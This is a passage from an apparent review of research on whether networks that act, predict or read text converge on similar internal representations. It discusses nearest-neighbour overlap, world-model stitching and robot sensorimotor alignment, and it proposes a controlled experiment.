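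The agent Milano and Nolfi discuss learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations from a program that could already do the tasks. None of its training data came from its own actions, so it was a passive learner, even though they contrast its learning through interaction with the passive learning of language models. It differed from language models in its training goal, which was to choose the demonstrator's next action.

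Milano and Nolfi compared the agent's vectors for all 108 instructions with those of other models by measuring nearest-neighbour overlap, which they call *precision at k*. The closest matches to the agent were three language models (LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek) and BLIP, which learned from images and captions. At k = 15, they report scores of 0.70 to 0.73 for these four models, although their table of averages gives 0.66 to 0.70. The three language models scored 0.83 to 0.93 with one another. CLIP, which also learned from images and captions, scored only 0.31 with the agent, and BERT, an older language model, scored 0.35.

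The choice of k makes a large difference, partly because the instructions are so alike. Each combines one of six opening phrases with one of three objects and one of six colours, so 18 instructions share each phrase. Suppose two networks agree only that instructions with the same phrase belong together, and arrange each group in unrelated ways. Each instruction then has 17 companions, and the expected overlap is k/17 for any k up to 17:

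| k | Agent and the three language models | Agent and random vectors | Networks that share only the grouping by phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The measured overlaps are roughly four-fifths of those in the last column. This shows that an overlap of 0.70 doesn't require any agreement within the groups. It doesn't prove that the networks grouped the instructions by phrase, since grouping by colour would give the same figures. Milano and Nolfi shuffled the instructions to rule out chance, but shuffling can't rule out an effect of shared wording. Shared wording doesn't guarantee a high score, though, because CLIP and BERT read the same sentences.

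Another test rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models and above 0.85 for BLIP, where a value near 1 means no relation. BLIP had done about as well as the language models in the comparison of neighbours, so the agent and BLIP may group the same instructions together but arrange them quite differently.

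### World models with different image encoders

Predicting the results of actions can also make networks more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built world models by combining a frozen *encoder*, which turns each image into features, with a *predictor*, which uses recent features and actions to predict the features of the next image. They used four kinds of encoder. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers, which let distant parts of an image affect one another directly. ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbouring patches.

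The researchers trained a predictor on each encoder in five simulated environments, including a maze, a room with a wall to get past, and a task with a rope. They measured how much each predictor's internal states overlapped with those of the predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which served as a fixed reference. Over ten rounds of training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more like the reference in most environments. The ResNet predictor generally stayed the least similar.

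This similarity between predictors might have come from their encoders, so Li and colleagues also measured the overlap between encoders. It was usually higher than the overlap between predictors after one round of training. By the tenth round, the overlap between predictors had often risen again, especially for the transformers, but the predictors had not generally become more like their own encoders. Learning to predict therefore seems to have produced some of the similarity. With up to 50 rounds of training, the transformers stayed closer to one another than to ResNet, but their similarity didn't keep rising.

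Similar representations were not necessary for success. In the maze, planning with the ResNet model succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with the three larger DINOv2 models. ResNet was the only convolutional encoder, so the experiment can't show whether convolution or something else set it apart.

For the stitching test, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and used the result to plan:

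| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in the maze | Success with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

All the combinations worked fairly well in the maze, but the two that began with MAE almost never succeeded in the wall task. Li and colleagues suggest that the MAE layers lacked information needed for planning, which no adapter could supply. But the complete MAE model succeeded in 56 per cent of wall trials, so its first three layers must have preserved much of the information it needed. The adapter may have failed to translate that information, or small errors may have grown as the planner predicted several steps ahead.

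All the models in this study received actions and learned to predict what followed. The results show that such models can become more alike, but they don't show whether these models also become more like models that never receive actions.

### What robots see and how they move

Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, compared a model's representation of a scene with the movement a robot made in it. For each of thousands of recorded episodes, they took the model's features for one camera image and the written instruction, along with the path of the robot's hand over the next few moments. They matched paths of similar shape even if one was faster. Their alignment score, a weighted form of nearest-neighbour overlap, is high when episodes with similar features also contain similar movements.

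Across 12 models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, this score had a correlation of 0.717 with success at simulated tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.91). This was the highest correlation among the ten path lengths that Xie and colleagues tried, and the lowest was 0.61. The models were not all independent, and without five closely related variants the correlation fell to 0.53 and was no longer statistically significant. The alignment was also weak, with all 12 models scoring below 0.04 on a measure where identical neighbourhoods would score about 1.

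As a control, Xie and colleagues measured alignment with the movements of the wrong kind of robot. For three models that control two-armed robots, alignment had a correlation with success of 0.999 when measured on recordings from a two-armed robot, and 0.246 on recordings from a one-armed robot. This suggests that the score depends on the robot's body as well as the general quality of the model's vision. But these were not the 12 models in the main result, and three models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

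A comparison by Xie and colleagues bears more directly on whether predictors already have the representations that control requires. They trained two copies of a model that had learned from images and text to control a robot, using the same method for both, but in one copy they froze the part that processes images. That copy's alignment score was 41 per cent lower than the other's, and its success rate was 40 per cent lower. Learning to act therefore usefully changed the visual representation, although the training data were again recorded demonstrations.

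Much of the data came from people operating robots by remote control, so a model could match the recorded movements closely and still be wrong about the effect of an unusual one.

Xie and colleagues also tested 14 frozen vision networks. The score's correlation with agents' success was 0.68 when the agents copied a few demonstrations, and 0.77 when they learned by trial and error from rewards based on how closely the network's features for the agent's view matched those for an expert's view. The correlation was not positive when the rewards came from the task itself, but earlier researchers had found those results too variable to rank the networks reliably. Xie and colleagues conclude that the score correlates with success when the learning method relies directly on the frozen features.

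### Agreement about the effects of actions

Two models can have identical representations but predict different effects for the same action. The agent that always chose the action a = 0.5z produced data that fit both a model in which its actions matter and one in which they do nothing. Both models can represent the state by z itself, which gives a neighbour overlap and a CKA of exactly 1, but their predictions differ for any new action. Calibrating the similarity scores wouldn't reveal this difference, because the representations really are identical. Stitching one model's encoder to the other's predictor wouldn't reveal it either, because the encoders are interchangeable and each predictor's output would stay the same.

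Measures that compare which inputs are neighbours can also miss agreement between models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers models that predict by comparing a vector for the input with a vector for each possible output. If these vectors are varied enough, two models that always give the same predictions must have representations related by an invertible linear map. Such a map can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose one model represents three lamps by position and brightness, as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second lamp is closest to the first. If another model multiplies position by three, the third lamp becomes closest to the first, although the two models contain the same information.

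*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, in networks with only linear layers, researchers can often predict one network's internal activity from another's even when the two compute different functions. By contrast, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that very closely matched representations nearly always supported similar accuracy on a task, though networks also often reached similar accuracy with quite different representations. But similar accuracy on ordinary data doesn't guarantee similar predictions about an untried action.

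Some researchers go beyond correlation by changing a network's activity and observing the effect. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transfers activity between two networks in both directions and checks whether each still behaves correctly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses the internal vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce a given word. Rotating this vector and adding it to a vision-language model's activity for one region of an image changed the object the model reported there. The same vector, rotated into an image classifier trained without text, raised the matching object's score above almost all others. Landau and Keren recommend this general direction because they think researchers should study what a network's activity does in a task instead of whether it converges in the abstract.

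These methods change the network rather than the world. A simple way to test predictions about changes to the world is to give two systems the same situation and proposed action, then compare the outcomes they predict. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey similarly compared how a robot model and a simulator responded to small changes in the robot's actions. A researcher could compare an agent's model with a predictor's in the same way, even if their internal vectors were not similar.

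Differences in training objective would complicate a comparison between predictors and systems that act. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares networks trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms and finds that the symmetries they represent depend on the learning objective. An agent trained on rewards might therefore learn different representations from a predictor even if acting itself had no effect.

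A clean experiment would use three copies of one network, all with the goal of predicting what happens next. The first would choose its own actions while learning. The second would learn from the first copy's complete record, as in the yoked comparisons. The third would learn from an equally long record in which nobody intervened. All three would then predict the results of actions absent from their training data. If the second copy did better than the third, the cause would be the interventions in its data. If the first did better than the second, the cause would be choosing the actions.
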